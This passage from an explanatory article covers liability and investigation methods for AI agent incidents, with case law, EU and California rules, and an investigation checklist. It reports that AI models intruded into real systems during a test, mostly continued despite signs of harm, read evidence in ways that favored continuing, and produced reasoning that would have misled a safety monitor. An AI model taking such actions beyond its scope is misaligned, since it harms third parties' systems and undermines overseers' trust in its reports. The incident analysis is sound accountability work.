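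The harmful package is a slightly harder case. Fifteen systems installed it, and their owners had chosen to accept software from the repository. That choice was a real acceptance promise, but it covered ordinary packages, not attacks. A company that automatically installs unfamiliar software can reduce its risk by isolating the machine that installs it, but failing to do so would not excuse the package's publisher.

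The method of Irwin and colleagues assigns no fault to the affected organizations, because they had no duty in the exercise. But the method needs a record of duties, and several important duties were missing from it. Nobody had set a boundary for the models, so they violated no recorded duty to stay within one. If the misunderstanding meant that neither company had the duty to isolate the environment, the method can't trace the fault to either company. The fault would then lie with the people who designed the arrangement.

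The method also traces duties to act, whereas an intrusion is an act that should not have happened. A company can still apply the method by requiring a signed isolation check before each run. If a run starts without the check, investigators can find out who was supposed to do it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes similar requirements for outside testers, who must verify isolation before every evaluation, state which systems are in scope, and monitor each run live. In it, Anthropic acknowledges that it had largely relied on one layer of defense.

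#### Running the failure again

Investigators can restart an AI agent at a chosen point in the record and change one thing to see what it does. This comes close to repeating the same week with Bob away, which they cannot do with Alice. Anthropic ran such tests repeatedly, and the results differed between models.

When the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorized, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. This suggests that the missing statement of scope contributed substantially to that incident. When the researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the environment was real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The false statement about internet access is therefore a poor explanation for the Mythos 5 incident, and more of the responsibility belongs to the developer, which trained the model.

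The internal research model's good decision also looks less reassuring because the model stopped in the actual incident but continued in most of the reruns. One run is weak evidence of how an agent will behave, even when the outcome is good.

These experiments changed Anthropic's judgment of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which models don't behave as their developer intends. In September it faulted the models for interpreting evidence in ways that favored continuing and for taking harmful actions to complete a narrow task. It also regretted relying on what the models said to make strong claims about what they believed. One of its monitors would have made the same mistake, because Mythos 5's written reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated.

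In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time, and only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the figures may not predict their conduct in real systems.

Anthropic was investigating its own models and tests, which is a reason for caution about how it divides the responsibility. It has engaged METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, to investigate with access to transcripts and employees. In July, Anthropic wrote that it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a sensible way to find repairs, because a company can change its own conduct without waiting for anyone else, but the approach does not settle who is liable.

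### Liability under current law

Courts and legislators have mostly declined to let companies shift responsibility to an AI agent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), for example, the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the bereavement discount later. The chatbot linked to a page on the same website that ruled this out. The airline argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

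The Moffatt decision is hard to reconcile with the Downstream Principle. Burgess writes that it doesn't help to blame a chatbot for a bad answer, and Moffatt could have checked the linked page. The tribunal found that he had reasonably relied on the chatbot, and that customers don't have to check one part of a company's website against another. A retailer whose agent promises a €180 refund should expect a similar argument. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind courts, so the case is persuasive at most.

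California has put the same idea into a statute. AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously. They can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or present evidence that someone else was at fault. If the owner of a server sued over an intrusion by an AI agent, the agent's developer could not use the agent's autonomy as a defense, but it could present evidence that a tester was at fault for leaving a connection open.

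#### Duties by role in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text, which defines a provider as a party that develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is a party that uses an AI system under its authority for something other than personal activity. A retailer that builds a refund agent around a purchased model may be both the provider and the deployer of that agent, while the model's developer is the model's provider, so an investigator should not assume that "provider" always means the company that trained the model.

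The most detailed duties concern high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Deployers will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties do not apply yet. The amendments that postponed them took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for standalone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems embedded in products. An ordinary refund agent is probably not high-risk.

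Some newer rules come close to the idea that each party answers for its own conduct. From December 2, 2026, the Digital AI Omnibus amendments prohibit certain AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, providers must take reasonable technical measures to prevent such output, while deployers violate the ban only if they use a system for that purpose.

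The Act excludes research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A supposedly isolated test that reaches real systems by accident fits neither category well. The Act mainly sets rules for regulators to enforce, so an injured party that wants compensation usually has to rely on other law.

#### Liability without fault

The EU's new Product Liability Directive is the clearest departure from the Downstream Principle. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault and, according to Inside Privacy, covers AI and other software. If an AI agent that controls a home's heating lets the pipes freeze because of a defect, the homeowner can claim for the damage without showing that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer cannot remove this liability through its terms and conditions.

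Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that the directive covers only products that reach the market or enter service after December 8, 2026. Older products remain under the previous rules, so an investigator has to establish when a product reached the market. Member states have until December 9 to put the directive into national law. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and twelve others had drafts.

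The directive also helps people who cannot examine the system that harmed them. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence in an understandable form, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult for the claimant. A developer that kept poor records may therefore have to disprove a claim. Under promise theory, by contrast, the downstream party should have protected itself, even if it had no practical way to examine what it received.

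The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) entitles individuals to compensation for injury, damage to property and the loss of certain data. It does not cover a purely financial loss such as a missing €180 refund, and companies cannot use it to claim for intrusions into their systems. Those claims need another legal basis, and the directive expressly allows claims under national law based on a contract, a warranty or someone's fault.

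### A checklist for an investigation

An investigator can combine the two methods with the legal rules. The order matters because evidence can disappear quickly and an early theory about the culprit can influence which records people look for.

1. **Stop the harm and preserve the evidence.** Suspend the agent's credentials, then save the prompts, logs, model version, tool settings and network configuration before anyone repairs them.
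2. **Find and notify everyone affected.** Include people and companies that had no relationship with the agent. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on July 24 and contacted the affected organizations on July 27. Its first search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, so check that the search covers all the records.
3. **List the promises in force at the time.** For each one, cite the contract, configuration or message in which the party made it. List separately anything that people merely assumed, such as the isolation of a test.
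4. **Match offers with acceptances.** Look for differences in amount, time and meaning. Note every party that had promised nothing.
5. **Decide which promises failed.** Use logs and outside evidence, and don't rely on the agent's explanation of its own conduct.
6. **Trace each failure upstream.** Ask whether the party had the permissions, information and help it needed. If it did not, find out who had undertaken to supply them.
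7. **Rerun the agent with one change at a time.** Restore the missing instruction, correct the false statement or substitute another model, all in an isolated environment. Repeat each version many times, because one run can mislead.
8. **Look downstream for missed chances to stop the harm.** Ask what each receiver knew, what it could have refused, and whether it had a real alternative. Treat the answers as a guide to repairs, not as proof of blame.
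9. **Judge the care that each party took.** Compare its conduct with its contracts, its own policies and normal practice in the field. Examine careless offers as well as careless acceptances.
10. **Apply the law of the place and date.** Identify each party's legal role, when the product reached the market, and any deadline for reporting the incident. A lawyer should do this early if the harm is serious.
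11. **Compensate the injured party before dividing the cost.** A customer should not have to wait while the retailer and the payment service argue about whose check failed.
12. **Replace each missing promise.** Name a party that can keep it, get that party's agreement, and set a date to test it. For the €1,200 refund, the retailer would promise to repair the wrapper's check, the payment service would promise to repair its limit, and both would send a test order above €150 before the agent resumes work.
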